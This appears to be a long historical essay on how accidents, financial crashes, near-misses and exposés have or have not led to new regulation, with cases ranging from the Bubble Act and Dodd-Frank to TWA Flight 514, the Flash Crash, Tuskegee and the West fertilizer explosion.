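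Germany went furthest after Fukushima, although its reactors faced no comparable tsunami risk. A centre-left government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, less than five months before the accident. Within days of the accident, she ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. The accident revived a policy that already had wide support, and it happened weeks before an important state election.

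### Whether the industry learned from its accidents

If people learn from accidents, later ones should be rarer or milder. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, tested this with a list of 175 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities around the world. The IAEA publishes no such list, so they compiled their own from news reports, official papers and academic work. They measured each event by its cost in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and focused on events that cost more than $20 million.

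The yearly number of such events per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards. It dropped significantly after Chernobyl and then levelled off at about 0.003, or slightly more than one event a year worldwide. In the study's 2015 preprint, the median cost of an event fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

The largest accidents did not become milder. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues model the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is proportional to x^−α. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, an event that has passed any given cost has a 28 percent chance of passing ten times that cost. When α is below 1, the average cost is infinite, so in practice the worst accident so far dominates any total. Wheatley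 and colleagues call the most extreme events "dragon kings", because the accidents that release the most radiation seem to escalate in a way that smaller ones do not.

On this evidence, the industry got better at preventing ordinary accidents but did not rule out catastrophic ones, which would make sense if operators learn most from what happens often. But the preprint suggests that utilities may have reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if plants were no safer. The drop after Chernobyl may partly reflect the American reforms of 1980, which took years to complete, or newer reactors with better equipment. Most of the evidence about catastrophes comes from two events.

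The choice of measure also matters. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 0.55 incidents per year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two afterwards. These figures do not adjust for the growing number of reactors, so the rise after Three Mile Island does not by itself show that the accident made nuclear power more dangerous.

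Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at accidents that melted a reactor core and found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. They estimated one core melt in every 3,704 years of reactor operation and expected more than one within a decade. None has happened at a power plant since Fukushima. But at the estimated rate, 400 reactors would still have about a one-in-five chance of running for fifteen years without a core melt, so the absence of core melts since 2011 is only weak evidence that the latest reforms have worked.

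## Financial crashes and the laws that followed

Stock markets have crashed many times in three centuries, so they allow a better test of the proverb than reactors or chemical plants, which have had only a few great accidents. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), Banner found that most of the major new rules on trading shares and bonds in England and America came right after crashes. Speculators took up faster stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone almost at once, but these technologies did not lead to a burst of new rules.

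London share prices fell in six periods between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new regulation during or soon after five of them. Prices were falling in about a third of those years, so some bills would have coincided with a slump by chance, but all of them would rarely have done so. New York passed the first significant American rules after a crash in 1792, and the federal securities acts followed the crash of 1929.

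Banner's explanation is that many people always distrust speculators. They think trading produces nothing, and they suspect speculators of manipulating prices and bending public policy to suit their bets. While prices rise, too many other people are making money to want restrictions. When prices fall, those people become critics too. On this account, a crash makes new laws possible by removing the opposition to them, even if legislators learn nothing new from it, whereas the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths alerted legislators to a gap in the law.

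Banner calls this a general trend and allows for exceptions in both directions. In October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in a day, but Congress passed nothing on the scale of the 1930s laws. Kansas began requiring a permit for selling securities in 1911, a year without a crash, and almost every other state had a securities law by 1933.

A law passed in anger may also achieve little. In the *Stock Jobbing Act 1733*, Parliament condemned the "wicked, pernicious and destructive Practice" of speculating in shares. It banned options, among other contracts. According to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons said in 1867 that the act had fallen into disuse because evidence was hard to get and nobody cared to enforce it.

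### The Bubble Act

Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, the most famous financial law of the eighteenth century, does not fit the trend. In February 1720 the South Sea Company, which had a monopoly of trade with Spanish America but did little trading, agreed to take over much of Britain's national debt. It wanted the government's creditors to swap their claims for its shares, so its directors pushed the share price up, partly by lending investors money to buy shares. According to The National Archives' *The South Sea Bubble of 1720* (2020), the price rose from almost £350 at the end of April to £950 at the end of June, peaked at around £1,050 and fell to £124 by December.

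The Bubble Act, which banned companies from raising money as corporations without a charter, received royal assent on 11 June, before the South Sea crash. Acheson, Aldous and Quinn (2023), in *The anatomy of a bubble company*, date the peak of South Sea shares to around early July. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, nevertheless attributes the act to a Parliament infuriated by the crash, but notes that the South Sea Company supported it to eliminate competitors. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence of the company's involvement and concludes that Parliament was serving the company's interests.

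The authorities may even have helped cause the crash. In August they acted against companies that had exceeded their charters, and some researchers link this to the collapse of insurance shares. Acheson and colleagues offer another explanation for the fall in shares of the London Assurance, a new insurer, which dropped 31.8 percent on 3 September. No news about the company explains the drop, but investors did not know whether it would still exchange their old subscription receipts for shares.

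After the crash, a parliamentary inquiry uncovered bribery and insider trading. Parliament confiscated directors' estates and sent the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Tower of London, but it left the markets much as they were. The Bubble Act, passed before the crash, made little difference either. Much of what it banned was already illegal, and almost nobody ever invoked it (Quinn 2020, *The South Sea Bubble 300 Years On*). Banner's article omits the act, and his claim that all English regulation of the period followed price falls is too strong unless the act counts as company law.

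### The panic of 1907

The United States did not create a central bank after its severe banking panics of 1873 and 1893. Unlike those panics, the panic of October 1907 began at New York's trust companies, state-chartered rivals of the banks. Depositors withdrew their money mainly from these companies, according to Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*. The trust companies kept cash worth about 5 percent of their deposits, against 25 percent at national banks, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*. The financier J. P. Morgan organised the rescue. Leading New York bankers could not easily manage a panic among firms outside their own association, and some economists think this difficulty persuaded them that the country needed a central bank.

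Congress responded in May 1908 with a law that let banks issue emergency currency and created a commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich to study reform. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this response feeble. That is a little harsh, because banks used the emergency currency heavily when war broke out in Europe in 1914, before the new central bank had opened.

Bankers and officials worked on Aldrich's plan at a secret meeting on Jekyll Island, Georgia, in November 1910. The plan gave the government only six of the 46 seats on the central bank's board. The Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic* recounts that legislators and bankers agreed on the problems but not on the solution. The Democrats campaigned against the plan and won the 1912 election. Representative Carter Glass then drafted a proposal for a system of regional banks, and President Wilson insisted on a supervisory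 board of presidential appointees. Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law* describes the negotiations in detail.

Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913, more than six years after the Panic of 1907. The panic had put a central bank on the agenda, but the 1912 election decided who would control it. The Act also matched the original problem only loosely, since it required national banks but not trust companies to join the new system.

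### From the crash of 1929 to the acts of 1933 and 1934

Share prices collapsed in October 1929, and by July 1932 the Dow Jones index had lost almost 90% of its value. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress passed no major securities law until three and a half years after the crash.

A Senate committee began investigating the stock market in 1932 but achieved little until it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, in January 1933. Within weeks he got Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, to admit that he had sold shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax. Pecora also showed that the bank's securities business had sold Peruvian bonds to the public despite internal warnings about Peru's credit. Mitchell resigned within days. By then voters had elected Franklin Roosevelt and a heavily Democratic Congress, and in March a new panic closed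 the banks.

The Securities Act of May 1933 required a company selling securities to the public to register them and publish a prospectus describing its business and finances. The company could start selling after twenty days unless the regulator objected. This resembled the drug clause of 1938, but the securities regulator could object only that the company had disclosed too little, not that its shares were a bad investment. The Banking Act of June 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, insured bank deposits and separated ordinary banking from the underwriting of securities. Members of Congress had already introduced some 150 bills to protect deposits since 1886, and Glass had been trying to separate the two businesses before Pecora arrived.

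The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the securities laws, brought stock exchanges under federal control, and required listed companies to report regularly. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* mentions that the 1932 collapse of the companies of Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish match magnate, also contributed to the two securities acts. The crash of 1929 turned people against the stock market, as Banner's explanation predicts, but it was not enough on its own to get a law through Congress.

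### The crisis of 2008 and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008 after heavy losses on mortgages, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. In the United States, unemployment reached ten percent, major share indices fell by half, and nearly nine million families lost their homes (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2020). President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, twenty-two months after Lehman failed.

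The Dodd-Frank Act set up a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Banks with $50 billion or more in assets had to meet stricter standards for capital, which absorbs losses, and for liquidity, meaning cash and assets they can sell quickly. They also had to pass regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and write plans for an orderly bankruptcy. If a large financial firm failed, the government could take it over and wind it down. Most standard derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price, had to go through clearing houses that guarantee payment. The Volcker rule banned banks from speculating on their own account, and a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversaw mortgages and other consumer loans. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such a bureau in 2007, before the worst of the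 crisis.

Congress left much of the detail of the Dodd-Frank Act to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the act required, and some 70 percent of them were final six years later. The Volcker rule took effect in July 2015. Leaving the details to regulators could also weaken or stall a requirement, as happened with Section 956, which told them to curb bonuses that encouraged reckless risks. According to Coffee, regulators proposed a rule in 2011 that let each large bank's board decide which employees, other than senior executives, it covered. They adopted neither that rule nor a revised version from 2016, and the next administration shelved the project.

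In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, with support from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve keep some of those standards for banks above $100 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one possibly too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender whose lax loans helped cause the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

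### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, passed $50 billion in assets in 2017 and held more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. Its chief executive had lobbied Congress to raise the asset threshold for stricter regulation. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months.

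The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April under its vice chair Michael Barr, blamed mainly the bank's managers but also the rollback. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough liquid assets to cover thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It also found that the change in policy had made supervisors less assertive.

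Defenders of the 2018 act replied that supervisors already had the power to intervene and had not used it. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Stress tests might have missed the danger, because the Federal Reserve's scenarios in those years generally combined a recession with low interest rates. The liquid assets that the old rule required could not save any bank that lost most of its deposits in two days.

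The last point is right about the final run, but the rule would have applied long before then. A bank that regulators had already found short of liquid assets would probably have had to buy fewer long-term bonds or grow more slowly. The rollback therefore made the failure more likely, though nobody can show that the old rules would have prevented it. The Federal Reserve is also partly responsible, because the 2018 act let it keep its rules for banks of this size and it chose to relax them in 2019.

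### Coffee's cycle

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the alternation of reform and retreat the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He explains it with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Each bank can gain or lose a lot from a rule, while each depositor or investor has little reason to spend time on it. A crisis angers the public enough that an ambitious politician can organise them and pass a law. When attention fades, the industry regains its advantage and weakens the law, first in the detailed rules, then in enforcement and finally in Congress.

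*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes two popular theories of financial law: that activists push laws through during crises nobody fully understands, and that entrenched interest groups design them. Coffee in effect uses one theory for each half of his cycle. He adds that rules against system-wide risk have especially weak political support because almost everyone likes easy credit, so even investors' usual allies may side with the banks.

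| Crisis | Law | Time to enactment | Later loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea crash, 1720 | Bubble Act | Passed before the crash | Main ban repealed in 1825 |
| Panic of 1907 | Federal Reserve Act | 6 years | None comparable |
| Crash of 1929 | Securities acts of 1933 and 1934 | 3½ and 4½ years | Eased from the 1980s |
| Crash of 1929 | Glass-Steagall | 3½ years | Eased in the 1980s, separation largely repealed in 1999 |
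| Crisis of 2008 | Dodd-Frank | 22 months | Threshold raised in 2018 |
| Bank failures of 2023 | No major law | None | Not applicable |

The dates support Coffee's claim about the direction of change more than his claim about its timing. The separation of banking from underwriting lasted 66 years, while the $50 billion threshold lasted eight. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whose conduct the reforms addressed, whereas after 2008 the public hated bailouts but had no strong feelings about how large a bank had to be to need stricter supervision. The Federal Reserve is a better test of his mechanism. Bankers had wanted a central bank, so the industry had no reason to lobby to abolish it, and Congress later gave it more power.

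By the end of 2025, regulators had not adopted the tighter rules they proposed after the bank failures of 2023, although the pattern after earlier crashes suggested they would. The July 2023 proposal included higher capital requirements for large banks and a requirement that banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealised losses on some of their bonds. The banks campaigned hard against it. Banner's explanation may help here. Few voters lost money, because the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit.

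Since then, the main changes have loosened the rules. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by almost half. In November regulators lowered a minimum capital requirement for the eight largest American banks, starting in April 2026. Coffee's account predicts changes like these, but loosening a rule can also correct a mistake. Regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, and Coffee himself accepts that laws written in a hurry can go too far, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did for small companies.

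In 2018 Coffee thought European rules were safer from this kind of retreat, because no single party or election can change policy across the European Union. But European banks compete with American ones, and in June 2025 the European Commission postponed new capital rules for banks' trading by another year, to January 2027, partly because the United States had not adopted its own version.

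## Reforms set off by near-misses and exposés

Legislators have even less reason to act after a near-miss than they did after the bank failures of 2023, because people outside the organisation may never hear of it. Engineers can still learn as much from a near-miss as from a disaster, since often the only difference is luck. For an exposé to lead to reform, somebody has to make an old harm seem urgent.

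### Two descents towards the same mountain

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared it for its approach when it was still 44 nautical miles out, but gave the crew no minimum altitude. The captain said "eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer started down. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

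The NTSB traced the crash to a misunderstanding of the phrase "cleared for the approach." The captain took it to mean that no high ground lay in his way, while the controller expected the crew to keep to the altitudes on their chart. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the nearest published route. The captain noticed this figure but decided it did not apply because he was not on that route. The chart's side view covered only the last few miles, where 1,800 feet was safe. About half an hour earlier, another crew with a similar clearance had asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

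Six weeks before the crash, a third crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says they worked for United Airlines. *Early Warning*, a history of incident reporting, says the weather was clear and they saw the mountain. The NTSB's account is more worrying because it says the crew realized their mistake only after landing.

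United had recently started a programme that let its pilots report dangers anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. The company contacted the Dulles control tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart. The pilots all read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend a change to the FAA. It reminded its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them "on their own", but it had no established way to warn other airlines' crews.

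The Air Force and TWA itself had also warned the FAA that pilots might misread the phrase, and the NTSB concluded that the agency had not responded to such concerns. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about dangers because they feared punishment.

### A reporting system outside the regulator

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in April 1975 and promised not to discipline people who filed a report in time, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and recklessness. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to an FAA chronology that appears in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The FAA came to accept that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could take away their licences, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It turned to NASA, the space agency, which also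 did aviation research and had no power to punish anyone. The new system opened on 15 April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) describes how it worked:

1. A pilot, a controller or anyone else described a danger on a postage-free form and sent it to NASA, normally within five days of the incident.
2. NASA staff checked the form for crimes and accidents, which had no protection. They passed crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the NTSB.
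3. From every other form they tore off the strip bearing the reporter's name, stamped it and posted it back as a receipt. They kept no copy, and they usually removed any other identifying details within two days.
4. If the FAA learned of the incident in some other way, it had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it in time. If somebody had, the FAA waived discipline against everyone involved, not just the person who wrote in.
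5. NASA analysed the reports and sent warnings to the FAA and the industry.

The FAA could still punish recklessness or gross negligence, but only on evidence that it had obtained without the report.

Under this system, a report like the United crew's could have led to a warning for every airline. In the first three months, NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and was generally getting more than 10,000 a month. These numbers are good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, because other safeguards arrived at the same time. After Flight 514, the FAA also told airlines to fit equipment that warns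 pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which FAA's *Boeing 727-231* describes as the most significant result of the accident. The rate of such crashes has since fallen from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in twenty million.

Both reforms followed 92 deaths. The near-miss before them had led only to a notice to one airline's pilots. The reporting system was meant to ensure that later near-misses led to more action, but it cannot make a regulator act on the reports. The FAA had records of thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport before the collision of January 2025. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford admitted to senators in 2026 "a failure to translate that data into action" (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). A National Academies review commissioned by Congress also found that the FAA and the Army had not dealt adequately with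 recurring collision risks, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

The chair of the NTSB gave a similar warning about Burbank, California, where pilots had reported six near-collisions in the air since January 2021. She said airlines had told her that nobody at the FAA was listening (AVweb's *NTSB Warns Of Midair Collision Risk At Burbank Airport*). The FAA replied that it had already lowered a nearby flight pattern by 200 feet.

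Confidentiality may contribute to this inaction. It brings in reports that people would otherwise never write, but an anonymous report rarely makes the news, so a regulator that ignores it comes under little outside pressure. In October 2026 the FAA went further and exempted most of the information that companies share through a joint government-industry safety group from freedom-of-information requests (AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). Companies will probably share more as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to tell what the FAA does with the information.

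### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the material that sealed the gap, and the fire burned for nearly seven hours. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*, it disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of a second, and only improvised water supplies prevented two meltdowns. The group is a long-standing critic of the industry, but What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*, on a personal website, also describes a narrow escape. The water in the first reactor fell from 201 inches above the core to 43, and the core was about an hour from being uncovered.

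The plant had back-up systems, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to destroy them all. A year and a day before the fire, federal inspectors had recorded their concern that the cable installations fell short of good industry practice (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*). According to the NRC, a general rule on fire protection had existed since February 1971, so the fire exposed a rule that was either too vague or unenforced.

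The NRC first issued guidance and then, in 1980, detailed requirements. Owners had to keep the cables of duplicate safety systems at least 20 feet apart or protect them with fire barriers and other measures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. These requirements closely matched the failure. But by then a reactor at Three Mile Island had melted down and the NRC was tightening its rules on many subjects, so the fire may not be the only reason for the final version.

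The rules were expensive for existing plants because their cables were already in place. Connecticut Light and Power challenged the rules in court and lost. Beyond Nuclear, which opposes nuclear power, says a widely used fire barrier was found in the 1990s to be combustible and to have passed fraudulent tests. The group also complains that the NRC let the first Browns Ferry reactor restart in 2007 without meeting the fire code that the reactor's own fire had prompted. Since 2004 the NRC has let owners comply instead by concentrating on the equipment that matters most to safety. Whether that is a rollback or a better rule depends on how reliable the owners' risk estimates are. Boulden (2024), in *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections*, calls the 1980 rules a model for governments around the world, though his consulting firm is named after them.

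### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, began their account with a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

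An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange where these futures traded stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, because many automated traders had withdrawn and some orders could be matched only with placeholder offers at a penny or $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier.

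The rest of the market had no comparable pause for individual shares. Exchanges had introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but the indices had not fallen far enough to trigger one. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began to replace this with price bands that move with the market and block trades outside them. They also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall, which the market reached on four days in March 2020.

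This was much faster than the NRC's response to Browns Ferry. Changing exchange software is easier than rebuilding a reactor's wiring, and the five-second pause had just shown that the remedy could work. The remedy also did not depend on knowing the exact cause, which people still dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but the regulators' report had not mentioned him, and many economists doubt that he had much effect. The halts also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds whose prices depend on other shares, and traders struggled to value those funds while so much of the market kept stopping.

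### How a lucky escape affects judgment

People do not always treat a near-miss as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had left a possible problem uninvestigated under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that the problem occurred but luck saved the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and well above the manager whose mission failed.

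In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. They all received the same estimate of the chance that a wheel would fail. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive more often. The same probability felt less dangerous to them, although they had not concluded that the estimate was wrong.

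Past survival is sometimes evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If an activity has a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, a risk no airline would accept, the chance of doing it thirty times without a disaster is still about 74 percent (0.99³⁰).

The effect of a near-miss depends on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked participants how they would prepare for a hurricane. People who read that their house had survived earlier storms undamaged planned fewer precautions than people who read nothing about the past. When participants also read that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car and would have hurt anyone inside, the complacency disappeared and they were more inclined to protect themselves. The researchers found the same pattern in choices about a Caribbean cruise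 and deep-water oil drilling.

These were hypothetical choices by individuals, and a legislature may behave differently, but the results fit the cases. At Browns Ferry, the margin of an hour was too narrow for anyone to take as a sign that the design worked. Near Reagan National, helicopters and airliners passed each other safely thousands of times, which made the arrangement look routine. Thalidomide was partly a near-miss for the United States, and the injured children in Europe showed Americans what they had escaped, much as the neighbour's car did in the experiment.

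### Plimsoll and the load line

Exposés depend less on imagination than near-misses do, because people have already been harmed. In Victorian Britain, sailors drowned every winter on overloaded and rotten merchant ships, usually one crew at a time. Owners could insure a ship for more than it was worth, so some had little to lose if it sank. A sailor who signed on and then refused to board could go to prison.

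Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Liberal MP, published *Our Seamen* in 1873. He wanted the government to survey ships and every hull to carry a line showing how deep it could safely sit in the water. Others had already proposed a load line, but Plimsoll added stories of drowned men and their families, and accusations against particular shipowners, some of whom sued him for libel. The government appointed a royal commission, which confirmed serious abuses but advised against a compulsory load line, partly because owners might then feel less responsible for their own ships.

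The official inquiry had gone against Plimsoll on his main proposal, but a scene in Parliament revived it. In July 1875, when the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, dropped that year's shipping bill, Plimsoll shouted at the House of Commons, called certain shipowners "villains" and refused to withdraw the word. He later apologised, but the public took his side, and within weeks the government had passed a temporary act. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made the load line permanent.

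A painted line was hard to oppose in public because it cost almost nothing, but carrying less cargo cost a good deal. The act, passed within three years of the campaign's start, let each owner decide where on the hull to put the line. An owner who painted it too high could obey the law and overload his ship as before. Parliament closed this gap only in 1890, seventeen years after the campaign began, when it made owners follow official rules on the line's position.

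### Nader and General Motors

Close to 50,000 people died on American roads in 1965. The country had passed its millionth road death in the early 1950s, but the deaths came one or two at a time, and officials and carmakers mostly blamed drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to build cars in which people would survive a crash and chose not to. In the first chapter, he blamed the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car, for drivers losing control.

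Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee had already begun hearings on car safety, and Nader had helped its staff. General Motors then hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and his sex life. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of the subcommittee and television cameras. The harassment had no bearing on whether the Corvair was dangerous, but it gave the public a culprit they could judge without understanding suspension systems.

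President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September, about nine months after the book came out. No one in either chamber had voted against it. The act required the government to set binding safety standards for new cars, and the first took effect in January 1968. They covered seat belts, steering columns that collapse instead of piercing the driver's chest, and other features that engineers already understood. Regulators had a draft to work from because the government had already written standards for the cars it bought.

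Nader's leading example, the Corvair, did not hold up as well as his general argument. In 1972 federal investigators concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than similar cars of its time. The case for crashworthy cars did not depend on the Corvair, and a law aimed only at its suspension would not have addressed most traffic deaths.

### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors wanted to find out from autopsies what syphilis does to the body. They did not tell the men what disease they had, and they withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The researchers openly published articles about the study in medical journals from 1936. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally in the 1960s, but a panel of doctors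 decided in 1969 to continue the study. Buxtun eventually gave the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972.

Doctors had been able to read about the men for 36 years. The exposé brought the facts to people who did not share the researchers' assumptions, and was sudden enough to resemble one of Birkland's focusing events. A government panel condemned the study, which ended that year, and survivors described their treatment to a Senate committee in 1973. Because the federal government itself was responsible, Congress could hardly leave the matter to the health service.

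The National Research Act of July 1974 created a commission to set out ethical principles for research on people. It also required institutions that receive federal research money to have a committee review such studies. AI Impacts also traces the act to a scandal at the Willowbrook institution in New York, where researchers had deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. An earlier exposé, in the 1960s, revealed that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Hearings and lawsuits followed, and more hospitals set up review committees, but Congress passed no comparable law. Because of those committees, Congress had a tested and fairly cheap remedy available in 1974.

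Regulation came two years after the newspaper story about the Tuskegee study and forty-two years after the study began. By the time the story appeared, dozens of the men in the study had died of syphilis or its complications, and some of their wives had caught the disease.

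## Catastrophes that left little lasting reform

The Tuskegee exposé led to a federal law within two years. Explosions of ammonium nitrate, a cheap fertiliser, have killed far more people over the past century than the Tuskegee study did, yet the main American rule on chemical accidents still does not cover it. Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, but it gives off oxygen that feeds a fire, and it can detonate if heated, confined or contaminated.

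### Texas City, 1947

On the morning of 16 April 1947, a fire started in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French ship loading ammonium nitrate at Texas City. The captain did not want water to ruin the cargo, so he had the hatches closed and steam pumped into the hold. The ship exploded about an hour later, and a second ship with the same cargo exploded that night. About 581 people died, including almost all of the town's volunteer firefighters.

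The danger was already known. In 1921 a similar fertiliser had exploded at Oppau, in Germany, and killed more than 500 people, and American forces had used ammonium nitrate in bombs during the Second World War. The fertiliser at Texas City came from government munitions plants, which were now supplying farmers in occupied countries. The plants coated the grains with wax to stop them caking and packed them in paper bags with no warning on the label.

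Survivors sued the government, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the law shielded the government from claims over planning decisions of this kind. Congress paid the victims nearly $17 million under a 1955 act. The Coast Guard, which already had authority over ships and docks, tightened its rules on loading the fertiliser. No federal agency had similar authority over inland warehouses, so states and towns remained responsible for their safety. In 2013 the county around West, Texas, still had no fire code.

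### West, 2013

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three other people, injured more than 260 and damaged over 150 buildings. The company had kept the fertiliser in plywood bins, although a 1985 review had advised against storing it near anything combustible, according to Insurance Journal (2013).

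The American laws passed after Bhopal applied to this plant but did not require emergency planning for its worst hazard, ammonium nitrate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), reports that the EPA's risk-management rule required the company to plan for a leak of ammonia gas, which it also stored, but did not list ammonium nitrate. The EPA had considered listing such reactive chemicals in the early 1990s but lacked a good method for estimating the harm they might do to a neighbourhood. The right-to-know act made the company report its stock of ammonium nitrate, but local officials had to write emergency plans only for a separate list of "extremely hazardous" substances, which did not include it.

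By 2002 the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, had identified 167 accidents with reactive chemicals and asked the EPA and OSHA to regulate the chemicals, but neither agency did. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal Report Released on West Fertilizer Explosion* recounts that OSHA had a storage rule for ammonium nitrate, but it was part of a standard on explosives that few people in the fertiliser trade knew about. A private insurer dropped West Fertilizer in 2009 because its managers had not made repairs, including to a corroded 440-volt cable. But the insurer's inspectors had not looked at the explosion hazard either, and the company found another insurer.

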